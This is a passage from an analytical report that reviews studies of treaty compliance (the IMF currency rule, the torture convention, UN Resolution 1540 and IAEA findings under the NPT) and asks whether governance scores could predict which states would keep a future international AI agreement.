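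tendency of non-signers to restrict = *α*<sub>N</sub> + *x*<sub>N</sub>*β*<sub>N</sub> + *ε*<sub>N</sub>

*w* and *x* stand for the measured conditions, *γ* and *β* for their effects, and *θ* and *α* for the starting levels. Everything unmeasured goes into *μ* and *ε*. A minister who believes in open markets makes the country more likely to sign, which raises *μ*, and less likely to restrict payments, which lowers *ε*. In an ordinary regression, the minister's influence would be counted as an effect of the treaty. If this happens often, *μ* and *ε* will be negatively correlated. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 for signers, which is statistically clear, and −0.34 for non-signers, which could be due to chance. Correcting for it reduced the largest effect of signing from 27 points to about 13, and von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

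Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. They argued that ratifying takes political effort, which deters governments that do not mean to comply. Breaking a ratified treaty also damages a government's reputation, which discourages those that did mean to comply from breaking it when circumstances change. They also thought that governments might improve their behavior early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty would be partly responsible for the earlier improvement. Von Stein had already considered this and doubted it, partly because countries behaved best in the year they signed and then slipped, whereas governments trying to build a reputation would be expected to keep complying.

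Their statistical criticisms are stronger. Von Stein had added a variable marking the years after signing to keep those years from influencing the first equation. Only countries that had signed could have this mark, so it predicted signing perfectly, and a model of this type has no valid solution when a variable does that. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model with both correlations set to zero, which removes only the correction for unmeasured differences. The estimated effect a year after a restriction rose only from 13 points to 16, so most of the drop from 27 came from other changes, especially in how the model handled time.

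Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, matching them on past restrictions, economic conditions and signs of commitment to open markets, such as membership of the world trade system. Signing lowered the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with a very wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 43. They could match only 42 to 47 of the 66 signers, and in the matched set they describe in detail, two-thirds of the signers still had restrictions the year before they signed. The comparison therefore overrepresents late reformers, for whom signing had the most left to change. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between signers and non-signers.

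Countries that sign probably do differ from those that don't, as von Stein argued, but signing probably also has some effect, as Simmons and Hopkins argued. The largest estimates of that effect are about half the raw 50-point gap between the two groups, and they apply only to the first few years after a country lifts its restrictions. In a later review, *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) described the available corrections for selection as "highly imperfect".

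Screening can help a forecaster, because if only willing governments sign, a signature is good evidence that a government will comply, whether or not the treaty causes it to. But this holds only if governments were free to stay out. An AI agreement would need a few particular states, and the others would press them hard to join or offer them something in return. A signature obtained that way is weaker evidence of a government's intentions. So is one from a government that loses nothing by signing, which may be common with human rights treaties.

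### Ratifying the torture convention and torturing anyway

The United Nations Convention against Torture took effect in 1987. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, counted how many states had ratified it without reservations and then violated it. In an average year up to 2004, 83 per cent of these states had at least one reported case of torture by the state, and 42 per cent had 50 or more. Among democracies, the figures were 77 and 30 per cent respectively. About four in five states, including Australia, Belgium, Japan and Spain, violated the convention in the year they ratified it.

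A single reported case is a strict test, but the rate of torture was high on either measure. The proportions were practically the same across all the states in the data, whether or not they had ratified, so knowing only that a state had ratified would not have helped predict whether it tortured people.

Powell and Staton explain this with a game between a government and a citizen it sees as a threat. A government that stays out of the convention pays a price in reputation, *p*. One that ratifies could face a lawsuit if it tortures someone. The victim has lost something worth *k*, would recover a share *b* of it in a court that works, and must spend *d* to bring the case. If *q* is the probability that the courts work, suing is worthwhile only when

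*q* × *b* × *k* > *d*

Suppose the victim has lost 100, could recover 80 and would spend 20 on the case. Suing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the courts work is above one in four. Where it is one in ten, nobody sues. A government there can ratify, avoid what it would lose by staying out, and go on torturing. Its only loss is *r*, the loss from the repression itself. It will torture anyone who threatens to take more than *r* from it, provided that person would also gain by attacking.

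With working courts, a government that tortures loses *p* whether it stays out of the treaty or joins and gets caught. It will therefore torture only if the threat is greater than *r* + *p*, and in that case it does better not to ratify. Powell and Staton see the United States as an example of caution about ratifying, because it ratified only with reservations that tied the definition of torture to its own courts' reading of the Constitution.

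They tested the argument on data from 1987 to 2000 with five measures of how well courts work. One is the share of a country's money not held as cash, on the theory that people trust banks more when courts enforce contracts. Another is the law-and-order scale in the guide that Simmons used. The other three are ratings of judicial independence that researchers coded from the US State Department's human rights reports. The table gives the estimated probability that a state had fully ratified the convention and also tortured people, first with weak courts and then with strong ones.

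| Measure of courts | Ratified, with at least one case of torture | Ratified, with at least 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money not held as cash | 88% → 76% | 63% → 44% |
| Law-and-order scale | 88% → 72% | 68% → 49% |
| Cingranelli and Richards's coding | 66% → 60% | 29% → 21% |
| Tate and Keith's coding | 62% → 62% | 34% → 29% |
| Howard and Carey's coding | 53% → 57% | 24% → 22% |

The probability falls in eight of the ten comparisons, and Powell and Staton count seven of those falls as statistically significant. They prefer the measure based on money, partly because experts who rate a country's courts may already know whether its police torture people. But the differences are modest given how far apart the compared countries are. The law-and-order figures compare a rating of 1 with the top rating of 6, and even at 6 the model's estimated chance that a state both ratified and tortured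 at least 50 people is 49 per cent.

These results come almost entirely from the data on torture rather than ratification. States with better courts tortured less on all five measures, and the difference was nearly always significant. They were significantly less likely to ratify only on the money measure. So there is good evidence that weak courts go with more torture, but the idea that weak courts make governments more willing to ratify is plausible and still mostly unsupported, as Powell and Staton more or less admit.

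States facing an armed conflict also tortured more, whichever measure of the courts Powell and Staton used. A planner looking only at a rating of the courts would have missed this. Courts can hold a government to a treaty only if somebody knows about the breach and has a reason to sue. Torture leaves a victim or a family with such a reason, but a secret AI training run has no obvious plaintiff, so the modest effect of good courts may not carry over to an AI agreement.

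### Why states fail to comply

The two treaties bear on an old dispute about why states break their promises. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom violate a treaty deliberately. More often the rules are unclear, or the government lacks the money, staff or authority to carry them out. In a passage quoted in Kreps and Arend's *Why States Follow the Rules* (2006), they compared treaties to speed limits. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate this because the aim is to keep violations within acceptable bounds. On this view, the best response to most failures is to clarify the rules and help the government comply.

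Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is generally high and that there is little enforcement, but denied that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and these don't need enforcement. High compliance with such treaties does not show that states would keep a demanding one with as little enforcement.

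If Chayes and Chayes are right, a governance score should be a useful predictor, and a low score is a reason to offer training and equipment. Environmental treaties provide some support for this. Simmons cites a 1998 comparison by Weiss and Jacobson of nine countries under five agreements, which found that administrative and technical capacity was crucial. But she points out that capacity matters less when a treaty requires governments to refrain from something. An AI agreement would probably include both duties to act and duties to refrain. Governments would need competent officials to register data centres, as they do to pass nuclear security laws, and restraint to stay below a limit on training runs.

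If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, a governance score will predict compliance mainly where complying is easy. To predict compliance with a demanding treaty, a planner would need to know what each state could gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

Neither account fits both treaties perfectly. The currency rule was reasonably clear, and states with capable bureaucracies broke it more often, which counts against Chayes and Chayes's account. But the IMF barely enforced the rule, and its borrowers, over which it had the most leverage, broke it more often than other countries. If anyone enforced the rule, investors probably did.

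The torture convention made real demands on many governments but had little enforcement beyond domestic courts, and governments violated it on a huge scale. This is roughly what one would expect from the work of Downs and his colleagues. State capacity may also have played a part. In most versions of Powell and Staton's model, states with more military and industrial strength tortured less, perhaps because professional security forces are harder to turn into torturers. Powell and Staton had expected the opposite, reasoning that stronger states could repress more easily.

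More recent work has not settled the matter. In a 2026 conference draft, *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, Dothan, Kovac and Spruk examined votes on 75 United Nations resolutions about violations of international law. The better a state's governance was compared with the violator's, the more likely the state was to vote for the resolution. In their main models, each extra point of difference on their index raised the probability by 2 to 4.5 percentage points. When they analysed democracies and autocracies separately, they found this relationship only among democracies.

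The draft counts a vote against a violator as a form of compliance. This is questionable because a government can condemn another state's breach while committing its own, and votes often follow alliances. Some of the coding is also doubtful. For example, the list of sample resolutions gives Argentina as the violator in a 1965 resolution on the Falkland Islands, 17 years before it invaded them. At most, the result for autocracies suggests that governance scores may not help distinguish between autocracies.

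Dothan and colleagues also describe Parente's 2023 study of Inter-American Court of Human Rights rulings against armed forces. It found that as a presidential election approached, governments became more likely to comply if the public distrusted the military and less likely if the public supported it. A yearly governance score would hardly change in the few months before an election.

Breaking currency rules or the ban on torture also endangers other parties less than breaking an arms control agreement does. Kreps and Arend describe the view that states keep economic and environmental agreements more readily than security agreements, because a partner who cheats on a security agreement can endanger a state's survival. When Iceland rationed foreign currency, it did not threaten any other state's safety. If governments come to see advanced AI as a military matter, the evidence from these two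 treaties will be a better guide to whether states would follow an AI agreement's licensing and reporting rules than to whether they would keep its limits on what they may build.

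## Governance scores against nuclear security duties

*Nonproliferation Regime Compliance* (Conroy, 2017) tested governance scores, including the CPI, against the duty to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and smugglers. The studies of the currency rule and the ban on torture mostly used ratings of courts, and neither rule is about weapons.

### A duty that states did not choose

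The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states from supporting any non-state group that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, moving or financing them, and must control their borders and exports. The Council asked every state to report within six months on what it had done.

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the part that allows sanctions and force, so the duties bind every UN member whatever treaties it has ratified. Several governments objected. Switzerland, Indonesia, Nigeria and India wanted assurances that the resolution did not approve enforcement in advance. Pakistan argued that no threat from non-state groups was imminent. Conroy finds this ironic because A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad, was Pakistani.

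States could not opt out of Resolution 1540, so it largely avoids the selection effect that von Stein found in the currency treaty. Conroy makes this point by drawing on Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, arguing that the real test is the behavior of states that would never have joined a voluntary version. Conroy sees little chance that the UN would punish a state merely for failing to report or legislate.

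### How Conroy measured compliance

Conroy took the measure of compliance from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington that has published an index of nuclear security since 2012. NTI's *Building a Framework for Assurance, Accountability, and Action* (2014) explains the second edition, which NTI produced with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gives countries scores from 0 to 100, where 100 is best. NTI judged the 25 countries that held at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in five categories:

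- the quantity of material and the number of sites
- security and control measures
- support for global norms, such as treaties and voluntary initiatives
- domestic commitments and capacity
- the "risk environment"

It judged the other 151 countries on only the last three. Most of the underlying questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a country has a national authority to carry out the convention on protecting nuclear material.

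Conroy used the index's overall scores for 2012 and 2014 as one outcome. The other was a single indicator from the index, also scored from 0 to 100, which covers whether a state has reported under Resolution 1540 and how far it has implemented the resolution.

Conroy then tried three rival measures of the rule of law as predictors: the WGI rule-of-law score, the CPI, and the share of a country's money not held as cash, which Powell and Staton had also used. Each went separately into the same equation:

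score = *a* + *b* × governance + *c* × political competition + *d* × regional average + error

"Political competition" is a rating from 1 to 5 of how freely opponents of the government can take part in politics. "Regional average" is the average score on the same outcome in the country's region. Conroy added it because Simmons had found that governments tend to follow their neighbours.

### What ten points on the CPI are worth

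Among countries alike in political competition and region, each additional CPI point was associated with 0.653 more points on the NTI index and 0.468 more on the 1540 score. A country ten CPI points less corrupt than another would therefore be expected to score about 6.5 points higher on the index and 4.7 points higher on the 1540 score. An equivalent difference in the WGI rule-of-law score, about half a point on the 0-to-5 scale that Conroy used, corresponds to 7.0 points on the index and 4.7 on the 1540 score.

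The three predictors have different scales, so the table shows the expected gain from a rise of one standard deviation in each. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the whole equation accounts for.

| Predictor | Gain on the NTI index | R² | Gain on the 1540 score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGI rule of law | 13.7 | 0.523 | 9.2 | 0.642 |
| CPI | 12.8 | 0.483 | 9.2 | 0.641 |
| Share of money not held as cash | 2.7 | 0.580 | 0.9 (could be chance) | 0.613 |

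The CPI and the rule-of-law score perform almost identically, as expected of two scores built from much the same sources. Conroy nevertheless calls the CPI the least valuable of the three measures for explaining the overall index, because its equation has the lowest R². This is misleading, because R² reflects every variable in the equation. The equation with the cash measure has the highest R² for the index, but the regional average accounts for most of that, and the cash measure contributes very little. Conroy also had cash figures for far fewer countries.

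The size of the errors matters more to a planner assessing one country. NTI scores have a standard deviation of 21.2, so an R² of 0.483 leaves a typical error of 21.2 × √(1 − 0.483), or about 15 points. That is more than twice the 6.5-point difference in NTI score associated with ten CPI points. If the errors follow a bell curve and two countries are ten CPI points apart, the one with the better CPI score will have the better NTI score about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. For the 1540 score, the figure is about 57.

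### Corruption on both sides of the equation

The NTI index partly measures corruption. Its risk-environment category has four indicators: political stability, effective governance, pervasiveness of corruption, and the presence of groups that want to acquire nuclear material illegally. NTI includes them because a bribed guard or a collapsing government makes theft easier. They belong in an index of nuclear security, but they make it a poor test of whether corruption predicts nuclear security, because some of the correlation comes from counting corruption in both measures.

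The indices may even draw on the same analysts. The 2012 index took its corruption and stability indicators from the Economist Intelligence Unit's existing data, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Unit's ratings are also among the sources of the CPI and the WGI.

Most countries have scores in only three categories, one of which is the risk environment. If the three counted equally, the risk environment moved point for point with the CPI, and the other two had no connection with corruption, the regression would still show a gain of about 0.33 index points for every CPI point. That is about half of Conroy's 0.653, and none of it would reflect how a state treats its nuclear duties. The real share could be larger or smaller, since NTI's panel of experts set the weights and the risk environment also covers matters such as armed conflict.

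The NTI index already includes the quality of a country's bureaucracy, so it would almost certainly correlate with the World Bank's score for regulatory quality. NTI reports that its results correlate well with that score, which it describes as an external factor. Conroy discusses several weaknesses in the data, including incomplete figures for 2014 and the different criteria for countries with and without nuclear material, but not this overlap.

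The 1540 score is a cleaner test than the overall index because it contains no corruption rating, while the overall index does. A rise of one standard deviation in the CPI goes with a rise of 0.60 standard deviations in the overall index, but only 0.28 in the 1540 score. The comparison is rough, partly because the regional average behaves so differently in the two equations.

Conroy plausibly argues that officials in very corrupt states are loyal to powerful patrons rather than to the state, so the tedious work of drafting laws and filing reports suffers. That work is extensive. Shirazyan, in *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, counts 179 states that have submitted reports, with an average of more than 145 measures each, and still finds gaps. An AI agreement that required states to pass licensing laws and report on them would impose a similar burden, and a corruption score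 would probably be a weak but real indicator of which states will fall behind on those duties.

Wealth could also explain some of this, since richer countries can afford more lawyers, customs officers and inspectors, and Conroy's equation does not include national income.

### Laws on paper

Conroy treats a high NTI score as compliance with the non-proliferation regime, the set of treaties and rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. But NTI states that its index "does not address proliferation risks" or disarmament. Its researchers looked mainly at regulations because governments would not let outsiders assess security at nuclear sites. Conroy accepts that enforcement is what ultimately counts, but uses legislation as a substitute because enforcement is hard to observe.

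In Conroy's tables, North Korea, which had left the NPT and tested nuclear weapons, scored 30 on the index in both years. That was higher than Chad, at 20, and Myanmar, at 21 and then 23, though neither has nuclear weapons. On the 1540 score, India had a perfect 100 and Pakistan had 80, though both had built nuclear weapons outside the NPT. These scores make sense because Resolution 1540 concerns private groups, and a nuclear-armed government has every reason to keep its material away from them. A state can therefore do well on both of Conroy's outcomes while doing what an arms control agreement exists to prevent.

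Kaplow (2014) used a more direct outcome, recorded violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, to test whether an institution's track record affects later compliance. He argued that where states comply only if others do, a history of good compliance should encourage more of it, and he found strong support for this. If he is right, the behaviour of other members matters here too, as Simmons found with the currency rule.

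The index also has critics in countries that score badly on it. *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, called the method faulty and objected to its treatment of corruption and to what IDSA saw as a Western bias. NTI defended its choices, for instance by noting that the one-kilogram threshold came from an IAEA document. India had some reason to be annoyed, since it scored about 40 overall despite scoring 100 for Resolution 1540. The complaint about bias has some merit, because the index gives credit for belonging to the US-launched Proliferation Security Initiative and to a partnership set up by the G-8 group of large economies. Membership of such initiatives depends on alliances as well as on care with nuclear material.

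### Mistakes in the tables

Conroy's printed results contain several errors, and they affect some conclusions more than others.

The equations that predict the overall index from the CPI and from the cash measure have the same constant, −2.526, and the same standard error for it. The constant fits only the cash equation, because in the CPI equation it would give an average country a score of about 6, while the actual average is 55. Conroy probably copied the line from one table to the other. The standard error for the WGI rule-of-law score, 4.614, also matches the one in the cash equation, but the confidence interval printed beside it, 12.0 to 15.5, implies a standard error of about 0.9.

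These mistakes don't affect the two CPI coefficients, whose standard errors and intervals are consistent. But the printed constant makes it impossible to calculate a country's expected score directly from the CPI equation.

The intervals are probably too narrow, however. Conroy's 343 CPI observations come from only about 170 countries, most of which appear twice, for 2012 and 2014. Few scores changed much in two years, so the second observation adds little information. Allowing for this could widen the intervals by up to 40 per cent, but those for both CPI coefficients would still lie clearly above zero.

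The regional results are less reliable, and they don't support Conroy's claim that countries tend to mirror their regions. In the equations for the overall index that use the CPI and the WGI, the regional coefficients are −36.2 and −29.8, which would mean that countries with better neighbours score worse. In the other four equations the coefficients lie between 0.89 and 1.11, which looks like strong regional influence but is mostly a result of including each country in its own regional average. Regressing scores on nothing except the averages of the groups they belong to always gives a coefficient of exactly 1, even when the groups are chosen at random. Conroy's figures therefore don't add to Simmons's evidence on neighbours, though that evidence may be sound.

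The political competition rating has a similar problem. Conroy found that it mattered little in the WGI equations but more in the CPI equation for the overall index. The dissertation reports an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 15.5 for this rating, both impossible on its 1-to-5 scale. It probably treated as ratings the large negative numbers that the source dataset uses to mark countries without a settled government.

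### Argentina, South Africa and Malaysia

Conroy also studied three countries closely. They came from another researcher's list of the 84 states that matter most for Resolution 1540. Conroy kept the states that were relevant to weapons or smuggling in several ways, then picked one each from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the WGI rule-of-law ranking. Conroy chose them without looking at their nuclear security scores, which is a fair way to set up a test.

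The table compares the actual 2014 scores with those expected from the CPI alone. The expected scores start from the average country, with a CPI score of 42.8, and apply Conroy's two coefficients, leaving out region and political competition.

| Country | CPI, 2012 and 2014 | NTI index expected, 2014 | NTI index actual, 2014 | 1540 score expected | 1540 score actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 35, 34 | 49 | 76 | 51 | 92 |
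| South Africa | 43, 44 | 56 | 71 | 56 | 100 |
| Malaysia | 49, 52 | 61 | 42 | 59 | 40 |

The CPI ranks Argentina, South Africa and Malaysia in the reverse order of their overall index scores. Malaysia had the best corruption score by a clear margin and the worst record on both outcomes. The WGI rule-of-law score did no better. Predictions based on it, also starting from the average, were off by 34 points for Argentina (27 with the CPI), 14 for South Africa (15) and 22 for Malaysia (19).

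Argentina had a history of coups, courts that rarely opposed the president, and a default on over $100 billion of foreign debt in 2001. But it also had decades of nuclear experience and ran three nuclear power plants. After years of rivalry, Argentina and Brazil had given up any plans for nuclear weapons and set up a joint inspection agency. Brazil also scored 100 for Resolution 1540. South Africa had built nuclear weapons, dismantled them as apartheid ended, and joined the NPT in 1991. Conroy suggests that after years of sanctions, South Africa had good reason to avoid controversy and protect its trade.

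Malaysia had never sought nuclear weapons and had only a research reactor. It matters because its ports handle the fourth-largest volume of containers in the world. Conroy thinks a government with so little nuclear activity may see laws of this kind as unnecessary. This is the most useful suggestion in the case studies because it fits all three countries. Argentina and South Africa already had a nuclear industry to regulate, so they probably had officials who understood the subject.

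Conroy's other explanations are harder to test. Malaysia scored below the average for Asia and the Pacific, but Conroy found that it looked typical after excluding Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. It also looked typical among members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), apart from Singapore, which scored 100 for Resolution 1540. Comparison with neighbours does not explain South Africa's score, because Botswana, Mozambique and Zimbabwe scored 20, 0 and 0, so Conroy turns to trading partners such as Britain and Germany. An analyst who can choose the comparison group after seeing the score can make almost any country look typical, so these explanations would not have helped anyone predict the scores.

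Conroy concludes that "predicting individual compliance is more complex than system compliance" and warns of an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern in a group holds for each of its members. The conclusion is right even without the three surprising countries, because an equation with a typical error of 15 points will often be badly wrong about individual states. The abstract also describes regional compliance and cooperation as better predictors than the rule of law. That is hard to accept when Argentina and South Africa both scored far above their regions.

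All three countries' index scores differed from the expected scores by at least the typical error. If the errors were random, that would happen only about one time in 30. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but Conroy chose them from the states that matter most to the resolution. Governance scores may be worse predictors for such states than for the many countries with no nuclear history. An AI agreement would also depend on a small number of unusual states.

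### Later editions of the index

NTI has since changed the index, which makes Conroy's analysis hard to repeat exactly. NTI (2020) ranked countries in three separate groups, up from two in the 2014 edition. The 2026 edition, *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership*, keeps three rankings. According to NTI, one covers the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, another covers the 154 countries and areas with less or none, and the third covers the 48 with nuclear facilities that could be sabotaged.

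Predictor and outcome still overlap in 2026, because corruption, effective governance and political stability count towards all three rankings. NTI now takes some of its conflict data from more detailed sources and maps fighting and violent protests by their distance from nuclear sites. This should make the index better at measuring risk, but it does not separate corruption from compliance. A researcher could avoid the overlap by leaving out the risk environment or by using only the score for Resolution 1540, which remains a separate indicator.

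Changes over time also fit poorly with the idea that corruption drives these scores. NTI found that 39 countries in the Global South significantly improved their implementation of Resolution 1540 between the 2020 and 2023 editions, while the world's average CPI score did not change. A government can pass a law or file an overdue report within months, perhaps with outside help, but its reputation for corruption takes much longer to change.

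NTI's *Restore forward progress on nuclear security* reports that the median score of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in the 2023 edition, the first fall since the index began. Eleven of the 22 scored lower for reassuring other states about their security, and the risk environment worsened in 12. The index counts political stability, so a country's score can fall when its politics become less stable even if its nuclear laws and guards have not changed.

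The George Mason University dissertation *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* notes that states worldwide have carried out fewer than half of their obligations under the resolution, and that few researchers have examined why some states do better than others.

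## Who joined and who broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Conroy's scores are only indirect evidence about arms control. The IAEA's Board of Governors provides more direct evidence when it finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement under the NPT.

### Six findings in 20 years

In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), Carlson counts six states that the Board had found in non-compliance. Most of the details below come from the case histories in Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015).

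| State | Date of finding | What it had not declared | How this came to light | Nearest CPI score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | A nuclear weapons programme | UN inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War | 2.2 (2003) |
| Romania | June 1992 | About 100 milligrams of plutonium, separated in 1985 | A new government reported its predecessor | 3.4 (1997) |
| North Korea | April 1993 | Some of its plutonium production | IAEA samples, then American satellite images | 1.0 (2011) |
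| Libya | 2004 | Uranium enrichment work | Its leader announced it after talks with Britain and the United States | 2.5 (2004) |
| Iran | September 2005, June 2025 | Uranium and plutonium work | Disclosures by exiles, then IAEA inspections | 2.9 (2005) |
| Syria | June 2011 | A probable reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 | 2.6 (2011) |

Transparency International published its first index in 1995, after the findings on Iraq, Romania and North Korea. It scored countries from 0 to 10 until 2012. Iraq's earliest score came 12 years after the finding and North Korea's came 18 years after, so these scores are only a rough guide to how the two countries were governed when they broke the rules.

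The Board made its first finding against Iran in September 2005, then waited while diplomacy continued before reporting Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Carlson incorrectly dates the finding itself to 2006.

Non-compliance has no agreed definition, as Carlson points out, but the term suggests a serious breach that undermines the purpose of the agreement. The IAEA Board can act if inspectors cannot verify that a state has not used nuclear material for a weapon, without having to prove that it has. The finding on Syria rested on the IAEA's judgement that the bombed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". The second finding on Iran concerned its failure to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025).

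The votes of the Board's 35 governments have become more divided. Thirty-one supported the finding on Iraq, 28 the one on North Korea and 22 the first on Iran, but only 17 supported the one on Syria. The 2025 resolution on Iran passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, as Murphy (2025) reported in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*.

The main problem with using treaty records to make predictions is that violations can take years to appear in them. In 1990 none of the six had a recorded violation. Romania's plutonium experiment stayed secret for seven years, and Libya had been working on enrichment for more than a decade when it admitted it.

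Three of the six sat on the Board. Iraq cast the only vote against the Board's finding on Iraq. Libya voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993. Syria voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the year before Israel destroyed the probable reactor in Syria.

North Korea's record contained one warning, a late safeguards agreement, but such delays were very common. The agreement was due within 18 months of North Korea joining the NPT in December 1985, and it took more than six years. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* puts the average delay at nearly ten years.

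A finding of non-compliance is some guide to what a state will do next. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, the Board found Iran non-compliant again, and Syria kept inspectors away from the bombed site. Romania and Libya returned to compliance, but Romania had already replaced the government responsible, and Libya's leader had decided to give up the programme before the Board acted. Iraq's programme ended under inspections that the Security Council imposed after a war.

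North Korea is also the only state to have left the treaty. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. The IAEA's Board then found it in non-compliance, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. It left for good in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. One exit in more than half a century is too few to support any statistical forecast, though the state that left was one the Board had already found in non-compliance.

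### Undeclared work in South Korea and Egypt

In 2004 South Korea admitted to nuclear experiments that it should have reported. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, describes them in *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*. In 1982 scientists separated 0.7 grams of plutonium, seven times as much as Romania had. In 2000 they used lasers to enrich 200 milligrams of uranium, to about 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent, which is theoretically high enough for a weapon. By then South Korea had signed an additional protocol allowing wider inspections, but it did not take effect until 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

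The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. It had respectable reasons, since the quantities were small, nothing suggested that the work was continuing, and South Korea had disclosed the laser experiments itself.

South Korea had been less open before, however. Findlay cites Pierre Goldschmidt, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, who says South Korea refused to acknowledge the plutonium work in 1999 and turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Goldschmidt thinks the Board's leniency was at least partly political. South Korea had lobbied Washington hard to avoid being treated like North Korea or Iran, and the American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting.

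Egypt's case was similar. IAEA staff noticed from scientific publications that Egypt had not declared some materials and activities, a few of them up to 40 years old. The Director General reported "repeated failures" to the Board in 2005, and the Board again made no finding. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt describes both cases as effectively non-compliance.

The finding against Romania looks odd beside these because its new government had requested the inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, later the IAEA's Director General, wrote that the government wanted to discredit the fallen dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The Board reported the matter to the Security Council only "for information purposes". Romania therefore has a violation on its record partly because its government wanted the violation exposed, while South Korea, whose case involved more plutonium and a history of denials,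 has none.

Kaplow's paper offers one explanation for such differences. It finds that, among states that sought nuclear weapons, those belonging to more nonproliferation agreements were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear sites, including threatened sanctions and attacks that governments only considered. Other governments seem to treat a state's memberships as a sign that its intentions are not too dangerous. The result disappears when Kaplow counts only attacks that took place, which are very rare. If this finding is right, a good treaty record can make punishment for the next violation less likely.

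South Korea also said that its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. A diplomat in Vienna doubted this, pointing to the expensive equipment and the involvement of 14 government scientists. If a company carried out a training run that an AI agreement forbade, outsiders might find it just as hard to tell what ministers knew.

### One flagged state in 20

Six violators among about 190 parties gives a base rate of roughly 3 per cent. Suppose a planner had flagged every country with a CPI score below 50. All six violators scored below 5 on the old scale, so the flag would have caught them all. But in the 2025 edition 122 of the 182 countries and territories scored below 50. Using that count as a rough guide,

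violators among all parties = 6 / 190 ≈ 3 per cent

violators among flagged countries = 6 / 122 ≈ 5 per cent

About one flagged country in 20 is a violator, and the planner would be suspecting 116 others for nothing.

Catching all six violators is only weak evidence that the flag works, because it covers two-thirds of the index. Picking 122 of the 182 names at random would catch all six about 9% of the time, since (122/182)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.09. A cut-off of 30 would flag far fewer countries and miss only Romania, but nobody would have known to choose it before seeing the list of violators.

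Adding South Korea and Egypt raises the base rate to about 4 per cent. They scored 4.5 and 3.2 out of 10 in 2004, so they would have been flagged too. South Korea has since risen above 60 out of 100, so a planner who judged its old experiments by today's score would wrongly conclude that the index did not flag it.

The base rate depends even more on what counts as a violation. Kaplow counts nine states, nearly 5 per cent of members, that sought nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT. In 1995, only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Nearly all the rest were required to have one, so on a strict reading more than 40 per cent of members may have been in breach of a clear duty. Most of these had little or no nuclear material and were late with the paperwork. By 2010, 87 per cent of members had an agreement.

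An AI agreement that required states to register data centres would probably lead to many late registrations and a few secret projects. The secret projects would worry the other parties far more.

### Does the treaty restrain states or sort them?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine countries have them today, although dozens could build them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out the debate over how much credit the NPT deserves for this.

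Optimists say that inspections make cheating easier to detect and that companies running nuclear power stations have reason to press their governments to comply. Pessimists reply that states join because they do not want nuclear weapons, and that the treaty cannot be enforced against a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Von Stein and Simmons had the same dispute over the IMF's currency rule.

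India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined the treaty, and the first three have nuclear weapons. No state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Staying out is therefore a far better predictor of nuclear weapons than any corruption score, although Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty opened for signature.

The treaty's own effect is hard to isolate. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second wanted them but joined under pressure or for help with nuclear energy, and then found cheating too difficult. The third ratified under one government, and a later government regretted it. Iran may belong to the third type, since the Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970 and the Islamic Republic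 inherited it nine years later. Nobody can reliably tell the types apart, because any government that wants a weapon will pretend that it doesn't.

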